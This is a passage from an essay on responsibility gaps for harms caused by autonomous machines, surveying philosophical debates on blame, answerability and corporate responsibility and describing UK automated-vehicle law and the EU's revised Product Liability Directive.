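The second premise is open to doubt. Suppose a man promises to repay a friend on Friday and loses all his money on Thursday. He still seems to have a reason to pay, which would explain why he owes her an apology and perhaps a later payment. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't "evaporate" when it is too late to act on it fully, but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If reasons for blame work like this, a responsibility gap is at least a coherent idea.

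Defenders can also define a gap differently. In *Instrumental Robots*, the worry is that no one is responsible although it seems that someone ought to be. This is not contradictory, just as a ship can lack a lookout it ought to have. But if someone carelessly left the post empty, that person is to blame and there is no gap. The argument for incoherence therefore works against one definition of a gap, but we still have to check in each case whether anyone was at fault.

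### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is the control gap. An agent has a control gap if its control falls short of the moral control it should have. An agent that can't grasp moral reasons should imitate moral control instead, and it has a control gap if it falls short of that. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to understand why running people over is wrong, but it should behave as if it did.

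How well an autonomous system should behave depends on risk. A drunk driver and a sober driver with the sun in her eyes might both hit a pedestrian. The drunk driver has a control gap because he exposed people to an unacceptable risk. If the sober driver took reasonable care, the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the result. Different agents can be held to different standards. We may forgive people for flaws that are part of being human, but a machine need not have those flaws, so a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a person may still not be good enough.

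A control gap can exist for a long time without hurting anyone. Uber's test car had one whenever it drove with Volvo's emergency braking off and a single, poorly supervised operator. If Herzberg had crossed a minute later, nobody would have looked for someone to blame, but the car would have been just as dangerous.

The people behind a machine therefore have what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a duty of moral control. It is a duty to make sure that the machine is in a position to behave properly, much as a surgeon has a duty to be rested before she operates. They describe four ways to fulfil it:

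- make the machine a moral agent, which on the usual view no machine is today
- give its operators meaningful human control
- add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage
- restrict where and how people use it, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas

The first two increase the control the machine has or imitates, while the last two reduce the risk so that the machine needs less control.

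This is useful advice for preventing harm, but it doesn't remove the problem of blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. Suppose an insulin pump passes every test a reasonable company would run, but has a flaw that makes it far more dangerous than anyone would accept. The pump has a control gap if we judge by the actual risk, yet nobody is to blame. If we judge instead by what people could have known, it has no control gap until somebody finds the flaw, even if it has already killed patients.

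### When the blame is too small

A responsibility gap may also be a matter of degree. Da Silva defines one as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and how much we should attribute according to strong intuitions. Danaher's retribution gap is similar, but concerns punishment.

Suppose an engineer skips a routine half-hour test, and as a result a care-home robot scalds three residents to death. A nurse who deliberately did the same would be a murderer, but the engineer was only careless. The engineer deserves some blame, but it seems too little for three deaths, so the case isn't settled by choosing between calling the deaths an accident and holding someone indirectly to blame.

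Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the comparison with the nurse another anthropomorphic mistake. If parents leave a stairgate open and their toddler pushes another child through it, we blame the parents for leaving it open. We don't think there is a responsibility gap just because nobody deserves the blame a murderer would.

A defender of gaps could drop the comparison and say that three deaths warrant a lot of blame, whoever or whatever caused them. But this raises the old question of whether bad luck can make a person more blameworthy. If it can, the engineer deserves more blame than a colleague who skipped the same test without causing any deaths. If it can't, the deaths warrant no more blame than the skipped test does. Either way, the engineer deserves all the blame that is fitting. To get a gap, the defender has to say that the deaths increase the fitting amount of blame by more than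 they increase the amount anyone deserves, and it is unclear what that extra blame would be for.

On Da Silva's definition, though, a gap still exists as long as the intuition is strong and widespread, even if it is mistaken. The argument about toddlers and nurses would then explain why people feel that blame is missing, but would not show that there is no gap.

### Is the machine really acting alone?

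The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that people worry about responsibility gaps because they think of machines as independent agents. He accepts that automated cars and weapons are agents of a kind, but points out that people set their goals, supervise them, and can stop or update them. He therefore compares them to subordinates in a collaboration led by humans. If an adult takes a six-year-old shoplifting, the adult is to blame even if the child takes the sweets. On this view, we should look for whoever is in charge of the machine. For one car that may be the driver, and for another it may be the company that monitors and updates it.

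*Instrumental Robots* replies that people use these machines as instruments rather than collaborating with them. Humans are in charge under either description. The bigger problem is that being in charge isn't enough for blame. If a shop assistant with a spotless record suddenly attacks a customer, the manager isn't to blame, despite having authority over the assistant. Nyholm's view helps identify whom to investigate, but those people may have a good excuse.

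*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gaps attributed to AI reduce to older problems. If only individuals can be responsible, what looks like a gap is the problem of many hands. If a group can also be responsible as a group, a company might be to blame even when none of its employees is. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly traces gaps to the way people structure delegation rather than to the complexity of the technology.

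This fits a case like Uber's, where many decisions contributed to one death. It fits less well if one hobbyist builds, trains, carefully tests and flies a drone by herself. If the drone then does something she couldn't have foreseen, nobody is to blame, but not because many people were involved.

Reducing one problem to another doesn't solve it, either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about groups that decide by voting on several questions, like Pettit's three workers. In such a group, any procedure that never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility (roughly, by making different people responsible for different parts of a decision) must let a single member dictate the outcome. So if the reduction is correct, AI may not create a new kind of gap, but the same kind could already exist in committees.

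### Do our practices decide who is responsible?

So far, both sides have assumed that a person must have certain abilities, such as control, before it is fair to hold them responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon contrast this with the view, which many philosophers find in Peter Strawson's work, that our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another determine who is responsible. They found no author who holds this second view and also believes in responsibility gaps.

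Daniel Tigard, one of the philosophers they place in this second group, argues that there is no gap because our practices of holding others responsible are flexible and include much more than blame. We already deal with an enormous range of individuals, and we can demand explanations from some and hold others to account in different ways. New machines may disrupt these practices, but the practices can adapt.

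However, practices can adapt badly. Toddlers wouldn't become responsible if most people started to blame them. Kneer and Christen found that people are quite willing to blame an AI system, and Oimann and Tollon think such evidence most threatens views like Tigard's, which may have to take seriously the idea of blaming robots. Society could also adapt by always blaming the operator, which would make every operator a moral crumple zone.

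The usual reply is that a reaction has to be fitting, not just common. If a swimmer mistakes a floating stick for a snake, her fear is understandable but doesn't fit the facts. This is a good reply, but it is hard to explain what makes blame fitting without going back to control and knowledge.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that the real difference between people and machines is vulnerability, and that control and knowledge are a distraction. Evidence from cognitive science suggests that people, too, have limited insight into and control over their own behaviour, yet we hold one another responsible, partly because doing so helps people become better agents. A person who hurts someone can be hurt by the victim's anger and needs other people's goodwill, while a machine has nothing to lose. This is a problem for Tigard because our practices of holding one another responsible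 may be flexible in many ways but still depend on both sides being vulnerable.

### Do we need someone to blame?

In 2022 Peter Königs asked defenders of gaps to say more precisely when gaps occur and what would be bad about them. One answer, Danaher's, is that people may lose trust in the law if they can't find anyone to punish. According to *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin 2024), Königs replies that penalties can satisfy the public's desire for justice even if they are justified only by their future effects. For example, a fine might make a company test its robots better, whether or not anyone deserves to suffer.

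Gogoshin assumes that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI. But she doesn't think AI itself causes them, and she denies that AI threatens anything about responsibility that is worth protecting. Philosophers have credited blame with many benefits, such as discouraging wrongdoing and making people more sensitive to moral reasons. She thinks the benefits worth having don't depend on anyone deserving blame, and that blame often does harm.

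This works better for some benefits than for others. According to one theory, blaming someone means protesting against how they treated you. A fine can prevent the next injury, but it doesn't show the victim that anyone wronged her. Königs could answer that if nobody treated her badly, she has nothing to protest against. That is convincing if her injury was an accident, but defenders of gaps dispute that it was.

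Kiener claims that AI leads to too much responsibility, not too little. By responsibility he means answerability. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away. He owes the parents an explanation of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it and an assurance that he took care.

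Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that skids off the road. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up in clear conditions, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are both answerable for it. A person's answerability doesn't shrink when others also contribute to the harm, so testers, regulators and interface designers who played a part may be answerable too.

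That creates a different difficulty. It isn't practical to make everyone answer, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unfair.

One objection is that a hundred people may owe the victim an explanation while none of them is to blame, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it isn't clear why we would still need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. This somewhat challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps, since they rarely say what blame would add. But Kiener's reply is an argument that gaps in blame don't matter much, not that they don't exist.

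### What victims are left with

Even an accidental injury may be harder to come to terms with when a machine caused it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that people make sense of being hurt partly by adjusting their feelings as they learn more about whoever hurt them. Suppose a stranger knocks a woman down some steps. She is furious until she learns that he was having a seizure. If a delivery robot knocks her down instead, she may learn a great deal about its software without finding any motive that would help her decide whether to stay angry. The engineers who built it may all have been careful, and they have never met her.

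The paper calls this a hermeneutic harm, meaning damage to a person's ability to understand what has happened to them. This harm adds to the injury and can occur whether or not responsibility gaps exist. Victims' distress therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap, and denying that gaps exist doesn't help the victims.

Defenders can use this to explain why a robot accident isn't quite like a storm. People chose how to build the robot, where to test it and when to release it, whereas nobody chose how the storm would behave. The woman can reasonably ask those people about their choices. This is a strong reason to hold them answerable, but a weaker reason to think blame is fitting, since their answers might show that they chose well.

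### Two concepts instead of one

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise concepts. The first is an epistemic responsibility gap, which is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and the second is a control misalignment, which is a fault in how control is distributed.

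The two problems need different solutions. If a driver says her brakes didn't respond and the carmaker says she never pressed the pedal, a data recorder could settle the question. If an operator is supposed to prevent crashes but can't know that the car is holding back its brakes, a recorder would only document the problem. Fixing it requires giving her an alert or different duties.

Authors often conflate these problems. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, for instance, defines responsibility gaps as situations in which responsibility is "difficult or impossible" to attribute to humans. "Difficult" might mean only that investigators lack evidence, while "impossible" suggests that no human is responsible.

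Neither new concept covers the case that worried Matthias, in which we know everything that happened and still find nobody to blame. Oimann and Tollon complain that people who deny gaps often treat them as a mere lack of knowledge, when the claim was that no one is responsible. The omission matters only if such cases occur, and defenders of responsibility gaps think they do.

### Which disagreements are only about words?

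If two people agree about what everyone did, how much blame each person deserves and what the victim can demand, but still argue about whether there is a "gap", they disagree only about the word. Much of the dispute between Kiener and Matthias is about the word, because Kiener looks for people who must answer and Matthias looks for someone at fault. They may still disagree about whether blame matters once people have answered.

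The labels can also mislead. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Königs among those who challenge or deny the existence of gaps, while Gogoshin lists him among those who think gaps exist but do no harm. Under either label, he asks what would be bad about such gaps.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. People disagree about whether blame can be fitting when a machine does something terrible and everyone behind it was careful, and about whether the severity of a harm affects how much blame anyone deserves. They also disagree about how specifically a developer must have foreseen a harm to be indirectly to blame for it. The stricter the requirement, the more deaths will count as accidents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can say that there is no gap however strict the requirement is, but it matters greatly to a bereaved family whether the company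 wronged them or they were unlucky.

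## Can someone take on the responsibility that nobody has?

Matthias's robot dog learnt that galloping saves battery power and then ran into a small child. Suppose its maker had tested it well, its owner had followed the instructions, and nobody could have foreseen the galloping. Some philosophers would call this an accident, but assume that blame is fitting and no human deserves it. The child's parents may want someone to blame. They may also want someone to explain what happened, pay the hospital bill, or make sure the dog never gallops indoors again. Several philosophers have proposed ways to find a person or company that could meet these demands, but most of the proposals would meet only some of them.

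### Accepting blame in advance

One proposal is that someone volunteer to take responsibility before anything goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for what happens in a war, but think he overlooked what they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high military or political rank would publicly accept responsibility for everything the army's autonomous robots do, including things she couldn't predict or influence. In return, she would enjoy the prestige of her office. They claim only that this agreement would settle who was responsible if an army used such robots, and they don't recommend using them.

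Blaming someone who had so little to do with a harm looks like scapegoating. Champagne and Tonkens reply that this person, unlike a scapegoat, agreed to take responsibility. They compare her agreement to a patient's consent to the risks of an operation. But if a known complication occurs, we don't blame the patient, who has only given up the right to complain. The comparison therefore shows that people can agree to bear a risk, but not that they can agree to be blameworthy.

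Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks more generally whether people can make themselves responsible for a harm simply by saying so. Philosophers call an ability like this a normative power. Promising is a familiar example, because someone who says "I promise to feed your cat" takes on a duty to do so.

Kiener thinks people have a power to take responsibility, but that using it can't make them blameworthy, because blame requires fault. The commander is to blame if she was careless and not if she was careful, whether or not she volunteered. Similarly, a man doesn't become a fitting target of hatred by announcing that he deserves it.

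Criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, so perhaps the commander could at least accept punishment. Kiener replies that such offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, unlike a war crime. The commander's consent doesn't help much either, because she would have to give it when she took the job, before she could foresee what the robots might do. Letting her decide case by case would be fairer, but she could then refuse, and the responsibility gap would remain.

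Champagne and Tonkens answered him ten years after their original paper, in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023). They extend the blank check to all autonomous robots and to whoever switches one on, and compare it with other ways of making a person answer for a robot, according to who starts the process and when.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
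|---|---|---|
| The person offers to answer | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people make the person answer | Framing | Scapegoat |

They prefer the blank check because the person agrees to it before anyone knows the outcome. Agreeing in advance may also make her hesitate before pressing the button. They reply to Kiener that this person is indirectly at fault, since the robot would have done nothing if she hadn't vouched for it and switched it on.

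This reply isn't convincing. The woman whose brakes failed also started her car, and the crash wouldn't have happened if she hadn't, but starting the car wasn't a fault. If switching on the robot was reckless, the person who did it is to blame even without a blank check.

Vouching for a robot is more like guaranteeing a loan. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan and he stops paying, she owes the bank money, but nobody blames her for his default. We would blame her only if she then refused to pay. A blank check could therefore cover the injured child's hospital bill without giving his parents anyone to blame for the injury.

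Whether this is fair depends on who signs. A general has power and prestige and can turn down the post. But suppose a delivery company requires the worker who switches on its robots each morning to accept responsibility in advance for whatever they do. Champagne and Tonkens stress that nobody has to accept, but the worker may lose his job if he refuses. Signing would then make him a moral crumple zone, and the company could point out that he had agreed to it.

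### Volunteering to answer

Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable before or after a harm occurs. This commits them to giving the people who were harmed an explanation of what happened. It may also commit them to apologising, checking on the injured person's recovery and taking precautions against a repeat. For example, an engineer who worked on the robot dog could visit the child's parents and tell them that she will answer for what it did.

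Kiener uses David Owens's theory of promises to explain why the engineer's words would create a duty. Owens thinks promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who has received a promise can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest in being owed an answer. The parents might learn the same facts from an insurance company's letter. But if the engineer owes them an explanation, they can demand a better one or tell her she has done enough, which gives them an active part in what happens next.

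The engineer also has reasons to volunteer. Kiener thinks that it would be generous of her, since she would be accepting a burden to help the family, and that it would acknowledge the effect her work has had on other people.

Kiener limits this power to people who helped develop or use the system, because if a stranger offered to answer for the dog, the parents might find it insulting or suspect an attempt to protect somebody else. He thinks an offer is worth more the closer the person was to the harm and the more important their contribution was. The person closest to the harm may not be the one who contributed most. The dog's owner was in the apartment but only switched it on, while the engineer was miles away but designed how it learns.

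Kiener admits that voluntary answerability might only narrow the gap, because people can usually decline. He thinks taking responsibility can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take it. Employers could also make it a condition of certain jobs. This seems fairer than a blank check, because the employee would owe people an answer but wouldn't have to accept punishment for something that wasn't her fault.

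However, a duty to explain doesn't give anyone the ability to explain. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if nobody can understand how an AI system reached a result, a human intermediary can't justify that result and can at best explain why people used the system. The engineer can tell the parents why the dog was designed to save power and how she tested it, but she may not be able to tell them why it galloped that afternoon.

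Apologies are a bigger problem for Kiener. He argues that a real apology requires responsibility, so the engineer could only express regret unless she took responsibility. But people normally apologise for doing something wrong, and she did nothing wrong. If taking responsibility can't make it fitting to blame her, it is hard to see how it could make that kind of apology fitting. Kiener needs another kind, which acknowledges a connection to the harm without admitting fault. The unlucky lorry driver who runs over a child could offer one, but he seems to owe it to the parents even if he never volunteers to take responsibility.

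This fits better with Kiener's later view that AI leaves too many people answerable, not too few. Volunteering is still useful on that view because it gives the parents a reason to turn to one engineer out of fifty, instead of picking one arbitrarily.

### Why repair requires less control than blame

In *Responsibility beyond Control*, Van de Poel and Sand (2023) describe a man who has a seizure during a conversation and slaps the woman he is talking to. He isn't to blame, but if she is badly hurt, he should call a doctor once he has recovered. This requires him to have control at that point, even though he had none when he hit her.

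Van de Poel and Sand also argue that people can reasonably take responsibility for preventing a future harm before they have control over it, and then try to gain that control. Suppose the engineer promises to keep the company's dogs from injuring any more children. She can't do this alone when she makes the promise, but she can get a speed limit added to the software, check from time to time that it works, and replace it if it doesn't.

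If she stops checking and a dog injures another child, she may be to blame for the second injury because she neglected a duty she took on by promising. This is the best way to keep part of what Champagne and Tonkens want. Somebody who vouches for a robot in advance could accept specific duties to test, watch and withdraw it, instead of accepting blame for whatever it does. This is also fairer to them, because they can fulfil those duties even if they can't predict what the robot will do.

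### Designers as parents or pet owners

Kiener thinks people can usually choose whether to take responsibility. Goetze argues in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that the designers of autonomous systems are often obliged to take it, even when they aren't to blame.

He models this on how we treat parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect his parents to apologise, make sure the cousin isn't hurt and help to clean up. They didn't pour the gravy, but if they only told the child off, as a stranger might, we would think they had misunderstood what it means to be a parent. Similarly, we expect a dog's owner to do something if the dog bites a passer-by.

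Goetze calls the relationship behind these duties moral entanglement. A parent has influenced their child so much that it is unclear where the parent's agency ends and the child's begins. Designers have a similar relationship to an autonomous system because they choose its training data and rewards and decide when training is finished. If the system causes harm, they should take on some of the duties of someone at fault. These might include apologising, explaining what happened, compensating the victims and changing the system.

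So Goetze would give the parents of the injured child an explanation and some form of repair. They would have nobody to blame unless the designers refused to take responsibility, which he thinks can be a wrong in itself. Designers can also take some credit for the good their systems do, like the owner of a dog that rescues a stranger. He warns that computing professionals can now accept praise for their technology and avoid putting right the harm it causes, so an arrangement that covers both is fairer.

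But designers don't fit the comparison very well. A dog's owner lives with it and can put it on a lead or give it away. An engineer may have spent six months working on one part of a robot, under a manager's instructions, and then left the company. She is more like the dog's breeder, while the family that keeps the robot, or the company that updates it, is more like the owner. Goetze accepts that users and the people who authorise a system are entangled with it too, but this leaves the child's parents with a long list of people and no obvious person to approach first.

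Goetze also says that the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. This seems to imply that an engineer who loves her work owes the parents more than a colleague who does the same job only for the money. Goetze could say that the role matters, not how someone feels about it, since an indifferent father is still a father. But authority seems a better guide than identity to who should repair the harm. Whoever can recall the dogs has the strongest duty to do so, even if the job means little to them.

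### Could the company be to blame?

In Pettit's example of the three workers, an employee who felt wronged by the pay cut couldn't blame any one of them, but she could blame the firm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organised groups are moral agents and can bear responsibility beyond that of their members. He thinks this may avoid responsibility gaps in some cases where a group causes harm that its members' individual responsibility doesn't fully cover.

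Unlike the proposals based on volunteering or entanglement, this one could provide someone to blame. People already blame groups. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* notes that we may demand compensation or fines from a group that does wrong, and may also resent a corporation or a state. Suppose the designers of the robot dog assumed that the testers would try it around children, and the testers assumed that the designers had ruled this use out. Both assumptions were reasonable, but the company had no procedure for comparing them. The company may then be at fault even if no employee is.

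But a company that had excellent procedures and still could not have foreseen the galloping has the same excuse as its engineers. Treating companies as agents can therefore help with the problem of many hands, but not with the problem Matthias described, in which a machine does something that even a well-run company couldn't predict.

Companies are better suited to answering for harm and repairing it than to being blamed. A company usually has records of how it built the dog, can recall it, and doesn't disappear when an engineer resigns. Punishing a company can be unfair because, as Champagne and Tonkens point out in their first paper, fines work by harming the interests of the people in it, many of whom may have had no part in the decision. Making it pay compensation is easier to justify, particularly if its owners have profited from selling the dogs.

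### Could the machine be responsible?

If a company can be a moral agent without a mind like a person's, perhaps an AI system can be one too. List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have designed them to function as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

According to Buddeberg, most philosophers think today's AI systems can't be responsible, because they lack freedom and the ability to act for reasons. Goetze discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that robots trained by reinforcement learning might respond to something like praise and blame, and replies that penalizing and retraining a machine is like training an aggressive dog. It may change what the machine does, but it doesn't treat the machine as a member of the moral community who should have known better.

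Even if a future machine understood moral reasons, its designers might have chosen the values it acted on, which could give it an excuse like the brainwashed man's. Blaming the robot dog would also do little for the child's parents, since it can't pay them and its apology would be only a recording.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects to both of List's conditions. He thinks that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also argues that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only by applying principles of group responsibility that are already independently justified. If he is right, the agreement may make it clearer which company will pay, but it doesn't explain why that company deserves blame.

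### Choosing whoever gave up control and expected to gain

In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes a rule that assigns most of the responsibility to whoever voluntarily gave up control expecting to benefit personally.

The maker of the robot dog meets both conditions. It chose to sell a machine that changes its own behaviour, and it expected to make money. It seems fair for those who hope to profit from a risk to pay for any harm that results. But expecting a profit isn't a fault, so this is a reason to make them pay but not to blame them.

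The dog's owner also meets both conditions, since he bought it for his own enjoyment and chose to let it run about. The rule needs a way to divide responsibility between him and the maker. Assigning responsibility based only on whether someone benefits could be harsh. For example, a blind man who buys a self-driving car gives up control and expects a large personal benefit, but he is far less able than the carmaker to make the car safe or to pay for a crash.

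The rule may not fit anyone in some responsibility gaps. Suppose a retired engineer builds a mine-clearing robot and gives it to a charity, and neither the engineer nor the charity's volunteers expect to gain anything. If the robot injures a farmer, it isn't clear that anyone meets the second condition. Gong could count the satisfaction of helping others as a personal benefit, but then the condition would exclude hardly anyone.

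Benefit may be a better basis for sharing future duties than for choosing one person to bear most of the responsibility. Buddeberg draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that responsibility for structural injustice extends to people who contribute to it or benefit from it, including many who aren't individually liable. Applied to robots, this might mean that customers who enjoy cheap deliveries should support better safety rules, without being to blame when a delivery robot hits someone.

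### Are some gaps welcome?

All these proposals assume that we should try to fill the gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that we should sometimes welcome it, because it can spare people tragic choices, such as a doctor's decision about who gets the last ventilator.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with a choice like this. People can persuade themselves that it wasn't really tragic, they can hand it to somebody else, or they can make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. Each has benefits and drawbacks. If the doctor passes the decision to a colleague, for example, the colleague has to bear it instead. Danaher thinks autonomous machines could reduce the drawbacks of delegation, but only if we accept that some responsibility gaps are a good thing.

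This argument is attractive from the doctor's point of view, but the machine doesn't make the choice any less tragic for the patients, and somebody still has to decide whether it should favour the younger patient or the one who arrived first. The hospital managers who buy the machine and the company that sells it would also prefer not to answer for the result, though they never had to make such choices at the bedside. If nobody is responsible, those who profit from the machine may gain the most, because they keep the money without having to explain themselves. As a review in Jotwell notes, Danaher is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so his argument needn't stop a court from making the hospital pay.

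A hospital may be able to spare the doctor this choice without leaving a responsibility gap. It could publish its rule for allocating ventilators, name the committee that approved it, and have that committee answer to patients' families. The committee would still have to make a hard decision, but it would do so in advance and wouldn't be choosing between two people it had met.

Danaher's argument applies only to tragic choices, and most harms caused by machines don't involve one. In the case of the galloping robot dog, the company wanted the battery to last longer, and nobody had to choose between two children. A responsibility gap there would save the company from answering to the child's parents without sparing anyone a terrible decision.

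## Whom does the law hold liable?

The child the robot dog ran into has a hospital bill, whether or not anyone is to blame for his injury. His parents may be able to make somebody pay it, but what they have to prove depends on the kind of claim they bring.

- **Negligence:** people must pay if they failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm.
- **Product liability:** a maker must pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful.
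- **Strict liability:** people must pay because of their connection to the harm, such as owning the dangerous animal that caused it, even if they were careful.

Lawyers often count product liability as strict liability because it does not require fault. But a product claim requires a defect, and a machine can hurt someone without being defective.

Of the three kinds of liability, negligence is the closest to blame. If the robot dog's maker tested it well and its owner followed the instructions, a negligence claim against either of them would probably fail. A product claim might still succeed, since people can reasonably expect a household robot not to run into small children. Under a strict liability rule for robots, the parents would only have to show that the dog caused the injury.

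Criminal law usually requires more than any of these. An order to pay compensation moves a loss from one person to another, which can be justified even if the payer did nothing wrong, for example because they profited from the risk or are better able to insure against it. A conviction publicly condemns someone and may send them to prison, which would be unfair to a careful engineer who couldn't have known about the danger. Serious offences therefore usually require intent, knowledge, recklessness or gross carelessness. Prosecutors must also prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, while someone claiming compensation normally only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

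### Britain's immunity for people in self-driving cars

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will change who is legally responsible for how a car drives in Great Britain. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road, ready to step in. A Level 2 car can't pass this test because it needs a driver to watch the road, so the driver remains liable.

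When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". If the car then jumps a red light or hits a cyclist, she doesn't commit a driving offence. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that she must stay awake, sober and in her seat, but needn't watch the road. She can't use her phone, but she can use the car's built-in screen, which switches off if she needs to take over.

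The immunity covers how the car drives but not the condition of the person in it. If a drunk man lets an authorised car drive him home and it hits a pedestrian, he could be prosecuted for being over the alcohol limit but not for careless driving. Sparing him the careless driving charge seems right if the car never signalled him to take over, because his drinking made no difference to the crash.

A car can ask its user to take over by issuing a "transition demand". She then has a set period in which to take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until it ends. After that, she is liable for the driving even if she hasn't touched the wheel. There are two protections for her:

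- If she takes over and something the car did earlier leads to an offence, she is guilty only if her own driving fell below that of a careful and competent driver. A car might hand her the wheel when a collision is already unavoidable, for instance.
- If she doesn't respond, the car must deal with that safely. If it carries on into a stationary lorry when it should have stopped, her immunity from driving offences still applies.

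The Act requires the transition period to be long enough for people to prepare to take control and then do so, but it doesn't set a length, and the government hasn't chosen one yet. The immunity's fairness depends partly on that choice, because if the period is too short, the law will hold people liable before they can drive well. The ten seconds in the UN rule for lane-keeping systems may be too few, since drivers in the study on public roads took longer than that to watch the road normally again.

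Some exceptions to the immunity are more ordinary, such as unpaid tolls and bad parking. The immunity also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. But there is no exception for a user who fails to notice a silent failure. Parliament has in effect accepted that it is unfair to tell people they needn't watch the road and then punish them for failing to see something.

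To use the immunity, she has to prove that the car was driving itself and that no transition period had run out. She would need the car's records to prove this. The Department for Transport is considering a rule that companies keep the relevant data for 39 months, which covers the three years people have to claim for an injury plus three months to retrieve it.

### The company that answers instead

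Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the company behind its software, which will be listed in a public register. The company has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal when it drives itself. If the car commits a traffic offence, the government can fine the company or suspend the car's authorisation without having to show that anyone at the company was careless.

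The company's criminal liability differs from a driver's, however, because the main offences that the UK Parliament created for these companies concern information. It is a crime to give the government false or misleading information about safety, or to withhold information that the rules require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that accurate information would have shown to be a risk.

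For most of these offences, prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so they have less to prove than in ordinary criminal law. But the company can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

A company can't go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals liable. Senior managers commit the same offence as the company if they consent to it. The government can also require the company to nominate a person who is responsible for its safety information. If the information is false, she is guilty unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions to prevent this. She must agree to the role beforehand. Her agreement resembles Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, but it is much fairer, because she accepts a specific duty that she can fulfil and has a defence if she does.

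Suppose a company tests its car thoroughly and tells the government everything it knows, but the car still kills a cyclist. There may be nobody to convict, because the user has immunity and the company committed no offence. General offences such as corporate manslaughter could still apply if the company had been grossly careless, but it wasn't. People who think someone should be blamed for the death will say that Parliament has written a responsibility gap into law, while others will say that it has recognised the death as an accident.

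Some vehicles will have nobody on board who can take over. For these, a second company, the licensed operator, will have to detect and deal with problems, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for the technology. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of a delivery van with mud on one of its sensors. If the van hits someone, each company may argue that the other should have prevented it, so the problem of many hands could remain even though the law has assigned the duties.

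Most of these rules aren't in force yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* reports that permits for automated taxi and bus services have been available since 15 May 2026. But the authorisation scheme, on which the immunity depends, is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Parliament must first approve a statement of what counts as safe. The Act requires the statement to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* describes this as "a materially higher bar than the average driver".

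### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985.

The new directive counts software as a product, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider how it is affected by any ability to keep learning after it is sold.

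This weakens the excuse Matthias gave the maker of his lift, that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, or from the lack of a safety update the maker could have supplied. Being able to send updates counts as control. So a company that can still update its robot dogs can't escape liability just because a dog learnt to gallop after it was sold.

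The directive also helps people who can't see inside the product. They still have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but:

- Once they have made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
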